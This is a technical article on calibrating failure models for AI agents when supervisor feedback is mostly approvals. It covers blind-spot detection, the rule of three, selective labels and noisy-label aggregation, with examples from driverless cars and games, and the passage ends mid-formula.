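# Calibrating an agent's estimates of where it fails when failures are rarely reported

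## Why mostly positive feedback says little about where an agent fails

An agent is an AI or robotic system that takes in a situation and selects an action, such as a warehouse robot, a driverless car or a language model that operates software. People who supervise an agent give feedback by letting an action stand or stepping in to correct it. Engineers can use that feedback to train a failure model, which gives the probability that the agent will fail in each situation. A driverless car with a good failure model could slow down or request human help where its driving is least dependable. However, most agents that reach supervised trials act acceptably nearly all the time, so the feedback is almost entirely approvals, and a long run of approvals constrains a failure model much less than one might expect from its length.

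*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that learned to drive in a simulator with no emergency vehicles. On a real road, it keeps going near an ambulance when it should pull over, because its representation of the scene has no feature that distinguishes the ambulance. In the version of this example in MIT CSAIL's article *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, the ambulance looks to the system like a large white car. Suppose the car drives alongside ten large white vehicles, and its supervisor approves nine times and objects once, when the vehicle is an ambulance with its siren on. The supervisor saw two kinds of situation, but the car's data record all ten cases as the same one. A majority vote over the supervisor's labels would mark that situation as safe.

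Such a case is a blind spot, meaning a situation, as the agent perceives it, that matches at least one real situation in which its chosen action is unacceptable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that, under this definition, one reliable objection is enough to show that a situation is a blind spot, but no number of approvals can show that it isn't, since the next white vehicle may be an ambulance. "Blind spot" is also a yes-or-no label, so it doesn't give the probability of failure. If one white vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance, the situation is certainly a blind spot, but the car fails in it only once in a thousand times.

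More practice in the simulator would not help, and a car that pulled over for every large white vehicle would also be dangerous. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore leave the driving policy unchanged and learn where its blind spots are likely to be. These predictions can trigger a request for human help.

### How often, and where

Take 10,000 actions that a supervisor has reviewed, and assume for the moment that every label is correct. Twenty of the actions were failures, and they cluster:

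| Situation | Actions | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside a large white vehicle | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Everywhere else | 9,900 | 10 | about 0.1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |

The prevalence of failure, or base rate, is the share of all cases that are failures, which here is 0.2%. A failure region is a set of situations in which the agent fails much more often than elsewhere. Driving beside a large white vehicle is one such region, and it makes up 1% of the driving but contains half of the failures.

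A failure model for this car can have poor calibration, poor discrimination or both. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the actions to which the model assigns a 10% chance of failure, about one in ten should fail. Discrimination is the ability to rank failures above successes, regardless of the exact probabilities. A model that assigns 0.2% to every action matches the observed frequency exactly but has no discrimination. A model that assigns 50% beside white vehicles and 0.5% elsewhere ranks the actions as well as the true rates do, but it predicts about 100 failures where 20 occurred. A model that labels every action safe is right 99.8% of the time. Ramakrishnan warns in the MIT CSAIL article that learning systems tend to move towards labelling everything safe, because unacceptable actions are so much rarer than acceptable ones.

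The overall failure rate is an average of the regional rates, weighted by how often each region comes up. The car fails 10% of the time in the 1% of driving that is near large white vehicles, and about 0.1% of the time in the other 99%, which makes about 0.2% overall. The regional rates can't be worked out from that total, because it is equally compatible with twenty failures scattered evenly over all driving and with all twenty happening beside white vehicles. The total also doesn't apply to a different mix of situations. In a city where large white vehicles accounted for 5% of the driving, the same car would fail about 0.6% of the time, three times as often.

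Safety engineers have a formal version of this distinction. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate the search for failures from the estimation of their probability. The search, which they call falsification, looks for any sequence of disturbances in the environment that makes the system violate a safety requirement. A related task looks for the most likely such sequence. Estimation asks for a single number,

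P(fail) = E[1{f(x) violates the requirement}],

where x is a random sequence of disturbances, f(x) is the course of events that follows from it, and the indicator 1{...} equals one when a violation occurs and zero otherwise. One counterexample proves that failure is possible and leaves its frequency open, while the expectation gives the frequency and averages away the location. A failure model has to keep the probability separate for each situation.

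The two questions get very different answers for driverless taxis. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, says its cars had driven over 270 million miles fully autonomously through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had. Yet the cars have had persistent trouble with school buses that stop to let children on or off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US vehicle-safety regulator, describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus but would, in certain circumstances, move off again before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo updated the software. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the update had worked, since most of the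 incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing it. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) lists 19 violations reported by schools in Austin and six by schools in Atlanta, and includes Waymo's statement that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026.

These figures do not give a failure rate for the region, which would require the number of stopped buses the cars met. Crash statistics also omit cases where a car passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone. The case does illustrate that an agent can have an excellent overall record and still need repair in one region. In October 2025, NHTSA knew of one incident in a fleet that had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. From this, it concluded that other, earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

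### The rule of three

A simple formula from medical statistics shows how much a run without failures can establish. Suppose that an agent fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which so clean a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use it, for n above 30, when reporting series of operations with no deaths or no complications. At n = 30 the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%. By n = 1,000 the difference is negligible.

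Testers of AI systems now use the same rule to plan their work. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark design for AI agents that act on networks, calls for a few hundred runs under each combination of conditions, because fewer clean runs could not support the claim that damage occurs less than 1% of the time. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model that produces harmful output on 0.1% of prompts will get through a test of 520 prompts without a single harmful answer 59% of the time, and a test of 2,100 prompts 12% of the time. If the true rate is 1%, it will pass the smaller test only 0.5% of the time. Approvals are therefore useful evidence against common failures, but it takes many more of them to rule out rare ones.

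The upper limit is easy to misread as an estimate. A clean run of 1,000 trials is compatible with a failure rate of 0.3% and with one of 0.001%, and the rule gives no way to tell which is more plausible. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that limits chosen out of caution can backfire when used in further predictions or decisions, and recommends stating what one already believes about the rate and updating that belief. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the pessimism compounds when several limits enter one calculation. For example, if 10,000 clean actions are spread evenly over 100 regions, each region has 100 clean actions and a limit of 3%. Averaging those limits gives 3% for the agent as a whole, a hundred times the 0.03% limit that the same actions support as a single run.

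### Why regions are harder than totals

The trial count in the rule of three includes only trials from the situations the claim covers. A thousand trials without a failure put the upper limit on the overall failure rate at about 0.3%. If only 30 of those trials involved one kind of situation, the upper limit for that kind is about 10%. The other 970 trials lower that limit only if we assume that this kind of situation resembles the rest.

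In the running example, the car is beside a large white vehicle in 1% of its actions, so a review of 1,000 randomly chosen actions would include about ten from this region. Even if the car fails in 10% of its actions there, there is a 35% chance that all ten go well. Showing that the region's failure rate is below 1% would take 300 actions there without a failure, which means reviewing some 30,000 actions in total. Each further region of the same size needs its own 300.

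These counts assume that trials are independent, but in real feedback they seldom are. Ten consecutive actions beside the same ambulance are closer to one trial than to ten. Kaur applies a standard correction for this to AI tests, in which many prompts are paraphrases of one another. If cases come in clusters of m, with a correlation ρ within each cluster, n cases carry roughly as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With clusters of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, a thousand cases are equivalent to about 290 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a run with no failures rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur treats the formula as a first approximation, but there is no doubt that such correlation raises the limit.

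With so few failures, chance can also make some regions look failure-prone when they are not. Suppose the 20 failures had no pattern and the 10,000 actions fell into 100 regions of equal size. Chance would then put two or more failures into one or two of the regions, giving each an apparent failure rate at least ten times the average. The ten failures in one region in the running example are far more than chance would produce, but a failure model that learned from regions with only two would direct requests for help to the wrong regions.

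Mostly positive feedback would be less of a problem if failures were scattered at random, because the overall failure rate would then be a good estimate of the failure probability everywhere. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume instead that blind spots are linked to features the agent can observe, such as a vehicle's size or colour. Without such a link, no failure model could generalise from the situations in its data to new ones. Language models provide some evidence for the assumption. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three models very large numbers of variants of school mathematics problems, with different names and quantities. For each model, there was one problem in which a single value accounted for between 81% and 86% of all the failures. For example, gpt-oss-20b repeatedly failed when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. They left out combinations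 of model and problem with too few failures to analyse, and they had a ready list of the quantities that could vary in each problem. No such list exists for a car on a public road, so its failures may cluster around a feature that nobody has identified.

### Few failures, noisy labels, unrepresentative feedback

Ramakrishnan and colleagues identify three obstacles to learning where an agent fails, and the same three recur in work on driverless cars and language models.

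The most obvious reason is that there are few failures to learn from. Even with the ten failures in 100 actions beside white vehicles, the 95% confidence interval for that region's true failure rate runs from about 5% to 18%, and most regions will have fewer failures. Resampling addresses this scarcity by changing the mix of failures and successes in the training data, and importance sampling does so by drawing cases where failures are common and reweighting them to recover the true rate.

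Labels are also noisy, so an approval can be wrong. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. According to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. A failure model trained on that answer would have received a "fine" label for a case in the middle of a failure region. The main remedy for such errors is label aggregation, which infers one true label from several noisy ones.

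Feedback can be accurate and plentiful but come from the wrong situations. For example, a careful human driver who demonstrates the task may never enter the positions in which the agent gets into trouble. Kaur states more generally that a clean test result on one distribution of inputs places no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless something is known about how the two relate, because inputs that are rare in the test may make up most of what the agent meets in use. Reweighting the feedback to match actual use can correct for this, as long as every situation that matters had some chance of appearing in the feedback.

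## Learning an agent's blind spots from a supervisor's feedback

In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues built an early system for learning where an agent fails from a supervisor's reactions, and it had to deal with scarce failures, noisy labels and unrepresentative feedback. The system takes an agent already trained in a simulator and a fixed number of labels from a supervisor who knows the real task. It then estimates how likely each situation the agent can perceive is to be a blind spot. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) expanded the experiments and added remedies for two weaknesses. Both studies used two simple video games and a simulated supervisor. They show what goes wrong even when the supervisor never tires or reacts late, but not how well the method would work with people.

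### Two ways a label can mislead

The formal definition of a blind spot separates what the agent observes, o, from the real situations s that can produce this observation. Write π(o) for the action that the agent learned in the simulator. The supervisor sees s itself. A function A(s, a) returns 0 if action a is acceptable in s and 1 if it is unacceptable. The observation o is a blind spot if

A(s, π(o)) = 1 for at least one real situation s that produces o.

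In the ambulance example, o is "large white vehicle alongside", π(o) is "keep driving", and s may be a delivery van or an ambulance with its siren on.

The supervisor's label applies to s, but the agent can only record it under o. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call the resulting confusion "state representation noise", and because of it, approvals never prove that a situation is safe. If one white vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance, the car will receive 100 approvals in a row about 90% of the time.

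Labels can also err in the opposite direction, by marking safe situations as unsafe. When the supervisor demonstrates the task, the agent compares each of the supervisor's actions with the one it would have taken. A match shows that the agent's action was acceptable, but a mismatch is weak evidence of an error because both actions can be fine, as when one driver changes lanes early and another changes late. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this action mismatch noise. An agent that treated every mismatch as an error would ask for help far too often.

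### From feedback to a cut-off

The system first collects a list of labels for each observation, such as nine approvals and one objection. It then passes the lists to the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which estimates how unreliable the labels are while inferring the true ones. The algorithm classifies each observation as "safe" or "blind spot" and gives a level of confidence. When the supervisor judges the agent's actions directly, a safe observation can never draw an objection. The researchers build this into the algorithm, which then only has to estimate the share of observations that are blind spots and how often a blind spot draws an objection. They can't simplify the algorithm this way when the labels come from comparing the agent's actions with demonstrations.

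A classifier then extends these verdicts to observations that nobody labelled. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, and give more weight to training cases with more confident labels. Since blind spots are rare, they repeat the blind-spot cases until both classes are the same size, which inflates the forest's predicted probabilities of a blind spot. They choose the forest's settings by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged observations that are blind spots) and recall (the share of blind spots that the model flags). A model that calls every observation safe has an F1 of zero, even though its accuracy can be high when blind spots are rare.

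In the last step, the researchers hold back 30% of the data without rebalancing its classes. They choose a cut-off t so that the share of held-out observations scoring above t equals the share of blind spots that Dawid–Skene estimated for the training data. If that share is 5%, then 5% of the held-out observations score above t. In use, the agent asks for help whenever an observation scores above t.

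The step that Ramakrishnan and colleagues call calibration only fits a cut-off and doesn't make the forest's probabilities more accurate. If every probability were half as large, the cut-off would halve too, and the agent would ask for help in the same situations. But one of their intended uses, weighing the chance of an error against the burden of a question, requires accurate probabilities. If a failure is a hundred times as bad as a question, the agent should ask whenever the chance of failure exceeds 1%, and it can't apply that rule if its estimate of that chance is wrong. Even accurate probabilities of a blind spot would not be enough, because an agent may fail only rarely in a situation that is certainly a blind spot.

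### Five kinds of feedback in two games

In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle at the bottom of the screen to catch falling fruit. It trains with good fruit only. In the version that stands in for the real world, bad fruit sometimes falls on the right-hand side, and the agent loses 100 points if the paddle is directly underneath. The agent cannot tell the two kinds of fruit apart. In FlappyBird, the agent learns to fly a bird high above the ground and swoop down between pipes. The "real" version adds copper pipes, and the agent loses 100 points for flying high near them. It cannot perceive what a pipe is made of.

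To simulate the supervisor, the researchers trained another agent that could see the missing features and used it to estimate how serious each possible mistake would be. A strict supervisor accepts only the best action, while a lenient one objects only to mistakes above a severity threshold, set at the 95th percentile of all possible mistakes in Catcher and the 70th in FlappyBird.

They compared five kinds of feedback, which differ in who picks the situations and what the label records. State representation noise affects all five.

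| Feedback | Who or what picks the situations | What the label records | Action mismatch noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, judged | Random draw | Whether the agent's action is acceptable | No |
| Random states, compared | Random draw | Whether agent and supervisor would act alike | Yes |
| Demonstrations, compared | Supervisor's own play | Whether agent and supervisor would act alike | Yes |
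| Demonstrations, reviewed | Supervisor's own play | As above, then a verdict on each difference | No |
| Corrections | Agent's play, until the supervisor steps in | Whether the agent's action is acceptable | No |

Nobody would supervise a robot by judging randomly drawn moments, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge. They include random states to separate the effect of noisy labels from the effect of where the labels come from. These are the F1 scores in Catcher, for observations that appeared in the feedback ("seen") and for new ones:

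| Feedback | Strict, seen | Strict, new | Lenient, seen | Lenient, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, judged | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states, compared | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, compared | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

When the states were random, action mismatch noise barely lowered scores because the aggregation step could undo it, whereas a majority vote on the same labels marked most states as safe. Scores fell by about half when the states came from someone playing the game, even with a strict supervisor and hardly any mismatch noise. The choice of states therefore lowered scores more than the errors in the labels did.

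A strict supervisor corrects the agent at its first departure from the best action, so corrections cover mostly the same states as demonstrations and score about the same. A lenient supervisor lets the agent move towards trouble before stepping in, which makes corrections more informative. Leniency doesn't make demonstrations more informative, and reviewing them in the lenient case lowered F1 on seen states from 0.209 to 0.084. The review made the labels more accurate by removing false objections, but it left few objections of any kind, and the estimated share of blind spots became unreliable.

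### Why reviewed demonstrations did worse than no questions at all

The researchers also let the agent play while asking for help wherever its score exceeded the cut-off. The supervisor answered each question with the best action. In FlappyBird, the average rewards were:

| Agent | Strict: reward | Strict: questions | Lenient: reward | Lenient: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 13 | 100% | 13 | 100% |
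| Never asks | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, compared | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |
| Corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |

With a lenient supervisor, an agent trained on corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, and it asked on only 14% of its moves. The agent trained on reviewed demonstrations did worse than one that never asked.

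A supervisor who knows about copper pipes flies low past them, so the demonstrations never show a bird that is already too high. At the low starting positions, the agent would have acted differently from the supervisor, but a lenient reviewer judges the difference harmless, so the model learns that those positions are safe. The agent then climbs without asking and reaches heights that no demonstration covered, where it also gets no warning. This explains why its few questions protected it so little. It doesn't fully explain why the agent did worse than one that never asked, though part of the 57-point difference could be chance, since the reported averages have no error bars.

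Demonstrations without a review did better because their false objections made the agent ask for help while it was still on the supervisor's safe path, and the answers kept it there. The same thing happened in Catcher, where unreviewed demonstrations gave a poor F1 score but a fairly high reward because the agent asked whenever it would have departed from the supervisor's play. An agent with a low F1 score can therefore still be cautious and useful, though it asks unnecessary questions.

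### Good ranking with a bad cut-off

The 2020 experiments exposed a problem with the cut-off. Ramakrishnan and colleagues replaced the supervisor who always demonstrated the best action with one who picked at random among acceptable actions. In Catcher, the more varied demonstrations made the model much better at telling blind spots from safe observations. Its AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen blind spot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe observation, rose from 0.6 to 0.96. But with 50,000 labels, the agent's reward fell from 45 to −10, and its requests for help fell from 29% of moves to 15%.

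The aggregation step underestimated the share of situations that were blind spots. The cut-off was set to match this estimate, so it was too high, and the agent stayed silent in situations it had ranked as dangerous. When the researchers supplied the true share, the agent with varied demonstrations earned much more than the one with optimal demonstrations.

A deployed agent doesn't know the true share of blind spots, so in one experiment the agent spent a third of its labels on optimal demonstrations to estimate it, and the rest on varied demonstrations to learn where the blind spots were. This worked much better than using varied demonstrations alone. But the optimal demonstrations helped because they led the model to mistake many safe situations for blind spots, which raised an estimate that would otherwise have been too low. These two errors may not offset each other as well in another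 task, so the estimate there could be far from the true share.

### Filling the gaps in corrections and demonstrations

Corrections also leave a gap, because a good supervisor steers the agent away before it reaches the worst places, and those places never get a label. To measure the effect of this gap, Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the Catcher agent continue into danger while the supervisor only recorded verdicts. The resulting model performed much better, but the experiment requires the accidents that supervision is supposed to prevent.

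Their safe substitute copies each objection to the next few observations the agent would probably have reached if nobody had stepped in. The system predicts these from the correction data by estimating which observation tends to follow when the agent takes a given action. In Catcher, this came close to the performance of the unsafe experiment. In FlappyBird, it brought the reward nearer to that of an agent that always asks. The copied labels are guesses, so some will wrongly flag safe situations. The researchers accept a little overprediction in exchange for a more cautious agent.

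How far forward to copy is a real trade-off, and Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, have since measured it with a related method. They train a driving policy in a simulator and show the human supervisor where the car is heading over the next second. When the supervisor takes over, the method applies the same correction to the next L predicted states. Their analysis bounds the remaining gap between the agent's performance and the human's by a quantity of order

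√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist,

where ε is the error left over from training, δ_pref measures how often the copied correction differs from what the person would really have done, and δ_dist measures how far the labelled states differ from those the agent visits. A larger L reduces δ_dist and increases δ_pref. In their driving tests, learning was most efficient at L = 4 and got worse with much longer horizons. With real people supervising, the policy reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps, compared with 46% for the best rival method, and people had to control the car for 29% of the steps instead of 49%. These are results about driving skill. They support spreading corrections a short way, but they don't test whether a failure model built from such labels would give accurate probabilities.

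The remedy for demonstrations is to add some corrections. Ramakrishnan and colleagues kept 250 demonstration labels in Catcher and 1,000 in FlappyBird, and gradually added labels from sessions in which the agent played under supervision. The agent's reward rose in both games, and the F1 score on seen states also rose in Catcher. The corrections supplied examples from states the agent reaches when it acts on its own, which a closer review of the demonstrations could not have supplied.

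### Labels that exist only where someone looked

The trouble with demonstrations is one case of a wider problem. A court that keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether that person would have returned for trial, so its records lack this outcome for the people it thought most risky. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their method, contraction, uses differences in leniency between decision-makers, since more lenient ones leave more outcomes on record. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem for AI that assists with decisions, where the evaluation data come from the decision system the AI is supposed to improve.

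Missing labels can reverse a model's ranking of patients by risk, as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) demonstrate with heart disease in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. Doctors confirm a blocked coronary artery by threading a catheter to the heart, and only the patients they select for this procedure have labels. The model uses only electrocardiograms (ECGs), while the doctor also knows about symptoms and blood tests. A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually gets a catheter only if something else is alarming. Among labeled patients, normal-looking ECGs therefore go together with disease that an ECG can't detect, and the model learns to associate a normal ECG with higher risk.

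Bayes' rule gives the size of the distortion. For a given ECG x, let a(x) be the chance of a test for patients with the hidden disease and b(x) the chance for patients without it. Then

odds of hidden disease among tested patients = odds in the population × a(x) / b(x).

In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, the most selective testing policy gave patients with the least alarming readings an 81.5% chance of being tested if they had the hidden disease and a 13.5% chance if they didn't. For these patients, the odds of disease were therefore six times the true value among those tested and about a fifth of it among those untested. Patients with the most alarming readings had a 90% chance of being tested whether or not they had the disease, so testing didn't distort their odds.

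In hospital data, three ECG models reached AUROCs between 0.740 and 0.770 for patients who had been tested with a catheter, but only between 0.381 and 0.478 for untested patients, which is worse than guessing. Untested patients have no catheter result, so Schubert and colleagues used serious cardiac events within 30 days as their outcome instead. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because models they trained only on types of heart attack visible in an ECG still had AUROCs between 0.680 and 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG unchanged, scored 0.310.

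An agent's blind spots fit this pattern closely because, by definition, they depend on something the supervisor can see and the agent can't. Suppose a taxi company reviews uneventful-looking drives only after a complaint. The reviewed drives would contain far more failures than the unreviewed ones that look the same to the car, so a failure model trained on the reviewed drives could rank quiet streets as more dangerous than busy junctions.

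An agent can even create the selection itself, because if it asks for help only where it expects to fail, it never learns about failures anywhere else. Learning theorists call this apple tasting, because a taster has to bite an apple to find out whether it is bad. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) analyses a version in which the learner receives the true label only when it predicts 1. In *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020), the problem arises in a classifier that predicts when a heuristic will disagree with an expert. The remedy is to consult the expert on a random sample of the cases where the classifier predicts agreement, with extra checks when one answer is much more common than the other.

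Random checks of this kind restore some chance of discovering any failure, but the chance is small when failures are rare. In the running example, a car that asks for help only beside large white vehicles would get labels for only 100 actions. The other 9,900 contain ten failures. A random check of 5% of those 9,900 would cover 495 actions and have about a 60% chance of missing all ten failures.

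### What a supervisor's silence means

A supervisor who watches every action may still fail to correct a mistake when it happens. Ramakrishnan and colleagues treat each action without an interruption as acceptable, which is correct for their simulated supervisor, but people are less consistent. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight participants supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for about 200,000 time steps in all. The researchers estimated the ratio of each action's value to that of the best action available, and found it was nearly the same whether or not people took over at that moment. People took over after a period in which the robot had stopped making progress or had lost ground. They had often let the action that caused the trouble pass, then objected to a later one that might have been harmless.

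One way to allow for a supervisor's slow reactions is to date the failure to before the takeover. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes Expert Intervention Learning, which counts states as bad from shortly before a person takes over until shortly before they hand back control. But it still counts every other state without an intervention as good enough.

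The right amount of backdating also depends on who is watching. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in early, while experts waited until the robot met an obstacle, although the type of scenario had a larger effect than expertise. When a robot meets an obstacle, an expert's silence may therefore mean that the expert is waiting to see whether it copes, while a novice's would mean that the novice sees no problem. Instructions can also change what silence means. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) cites an experiment in which researchers did this by telling trainers that the agent would take silence as praise or as criticism. It also reports that some trainers mostly reward, some mostly punish and some do very little of either.

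When a user approves a software agent's action, it may mean that nobody paid attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but the company also suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. A failure model trained on such logs should treat a click after a careful reading, a reflexive click and an automatic approval as different evidence, but the logs may record all three as "approved".

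An agent can learn more from a supervisor's silence if it models when supervisors intervene. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models the decision to intervene, so that the absence of an intervention also carries information about the robot's action, and it can train a policy from only a handful of interventions. The benefit depends on how well the model fits the actual supervisors. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning algorithms by their success with real supervisors, then repeated the ranking with simulated ones. A simulated supervisor that reacts to stalled progress reproduced the human ranking exactly, while one that reacts to each bad action matched it less closely. They had tuned the progress model on recordings of human supervisors, so a different group of people or a different task might need other settings.

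## Combining noisy labels when failures are rare

Label aggregation, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues applied to their game agents, can combine labels from several people or several language models. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* that very few studies have examined how it works when one class is rare. Rarity makes aggregation harder because false alarms on the many successes can outnumber the true failures, and because it is hard to estimate from a few failures how well each rater catches them.

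### Majority vote at 1% prevalence

Suppose three raters review 10,000 actions, of which 100 are failures. Each rater has a sensitivity of 0.7, so they flag 70% of the failures, and a specificity of 0.95, so they pass 95% of the successes. Assume also that they err independently. These are the expected results:

| Flags out of three | Failures | Successes | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
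| 0 | 2.7 | 8,488 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 18.9 | 1,340 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 44.1 | 70.5 | 38% |
| 3 | 34.3 | 1.2 | 97% |

A majority vote finds 78 of the 100 failures and raises 72 false alarms, while a single rater would find 70 and raise 495. Even so, almost half of the actions that the vote labels as failures are successes.

Bayes' rule gives the probabilities in the last column. For two flags and one pass,

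odds of failure = (1/99) × (0.7/0.05)² × (0.3/0.95) ≈ 0.63,

which is a probability of about 38%. If half of all actions were failures, the same votes would mean a probability of 98%. Majority vote ignores this difference because it takes no account of prevalence.

On a logarithmic scale, the votes simply add up:

log-odds of failure = −4.60 + 2.64 × flags − 1.15 × passes.

The first term comes from the prevalence. A flag counts for more than a pass because these raters seldom raise false alarms but often miss failures. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that majority vote is the best rule for independent raters of equal accuracy. Their proof relies on shuffling the answer options at random, so that every option is correct equally often. A tester can shuffle the options when a judge picks the better of answers A and B. The labels "failure" and "fine" can't be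 shuffled this way because their meanings are fixed, so the prevalence term stays.

Labeling cases with two flags as successes would miss 44 of the 100 failures, and labeling them as failures would add 71 false ones. Engineers can avoid this choice by training the failure model on the probability of failure, 0.38, instead of a yes-or-no label.

More raters would also help if, for each class, the average rater is right more than half the time. Under that condition, which Singer and colleagues set out, majority vote converges on the right label as the number of independent raters grows. The theorem holds however rare the class is, so low sensitivity threatens a large panel more than rarity does, although the two often occur together.

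### The Dawid–Skene model

In practice nobody knows the raters' sensitivity and specificity in advance. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates them from the labels alone. The model treats each case's true label as a hidden variable and has two kinds of parameter. One is the prevalence π. The other is a confusion matrix for each rater, a table of how often the rater gives each label to cases of each true class. With two classes, a rater's matrix contains only two independent numbers, the sensitivity a and the specificity b:

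| True label | Rater flags | Rater passes |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | a | 1 − a |
| Success | 1 − b | b |

The variable x is 1 if rater r flags case i and 0 if not. In the model, the raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Expectation–maximisation fits the model by starting from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and alternating between two steps.

The expectation step holds the parameters fixed and calculates the probability qᵢ that each case is a failure:

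Fᵢ = product over raters of aᵣ for a flag or (1 − aᵣ) for a pass

Sᵢ = product over raters of (1 − bᵣ) for a flag or bᵣ for a pass

qᵢ = π Fᵢ / (π Fᵢ + (1 − π) Sᵢ)

The maximisation step holds these probabilities fixed and re-estimates the parameters, counting each case as a fraction qᵢ of a failure and 1 − qᵢ of a success:

π = average of qᵢ

aᵣ = Σ qᵢ x / Σ qᵢ

bᵣ = Σ (1 − qᵢ)(1 − x) / Σ (1 − qᵢ)

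The sums for a rater cover only the cases that the rater labelled. The two steps repeat until the numbers settle.

In the example above, the majority vote treats every action with two flags as a certain failure and estimates the prevalence at 1.5%. After one round of both steps, the estimated probability that an action with two flags is a failure falls to 52%, and after another round to 44%. It then gradually approaches the correct 38%, while the estimated prevalence approaches 1%. The method recovers the right answer here without any true labels, but only because the example satisfies its assumptions and uses expected counts, which have no sampling noise.

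### When an objection is always right

Some feedback errs in only one direction. A supervisor who never objects to an acceptable action has a specificity of 1, so only the approvals leave any doubt. Suppose that a share p of situations are blind spots, and that a blind spot looks fine on a share m of visits. After n approvals and no objection,

P(blind spot) = p mⁿ / (p mⁿ + 1 − p).

With p = 5% and m = 90%, ten approvals lower the probability only from 5% to about 1.8%, and 38 approvals are needed to bring it below 0.1%. For the large white vehicle that is an ambulance once in a thousand encounters, 100 approvals lower the probability only to about 4.5%.

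Assuming that objections are never wrong strongly affects the result. Suppose the supervisor objects by mistake on 0.5% of visits to safe situations. A situation with one objection in ten visits then has about a 30% probability of being a blind spot, rather than 100%, because safe situations are so much more common. A model with the specificity fixed at 1 can't correct for a mistaken objection, however many approvals follow it.

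### Raters who are good at only one class

Dawid–Skene allows a rater to be good at recognising successes and poor at recognising failures. But it assumes that every failure is equally easy to spot. Another established model, GLAD, lets cases vary in difficulty but gives each rater a single ability, which forces sensitivity and specificity to be equal on any given case. Singer and colleagues combine the two ideas in CC-Rasch, short for class-conditional Rasch. The Rasch model comes from educational testing, where a student's chance of answering correctly depends on ability minus difficulty. In CC-Rasch,

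P(rater r labels case i correctly | true class k) = σ(α − β), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

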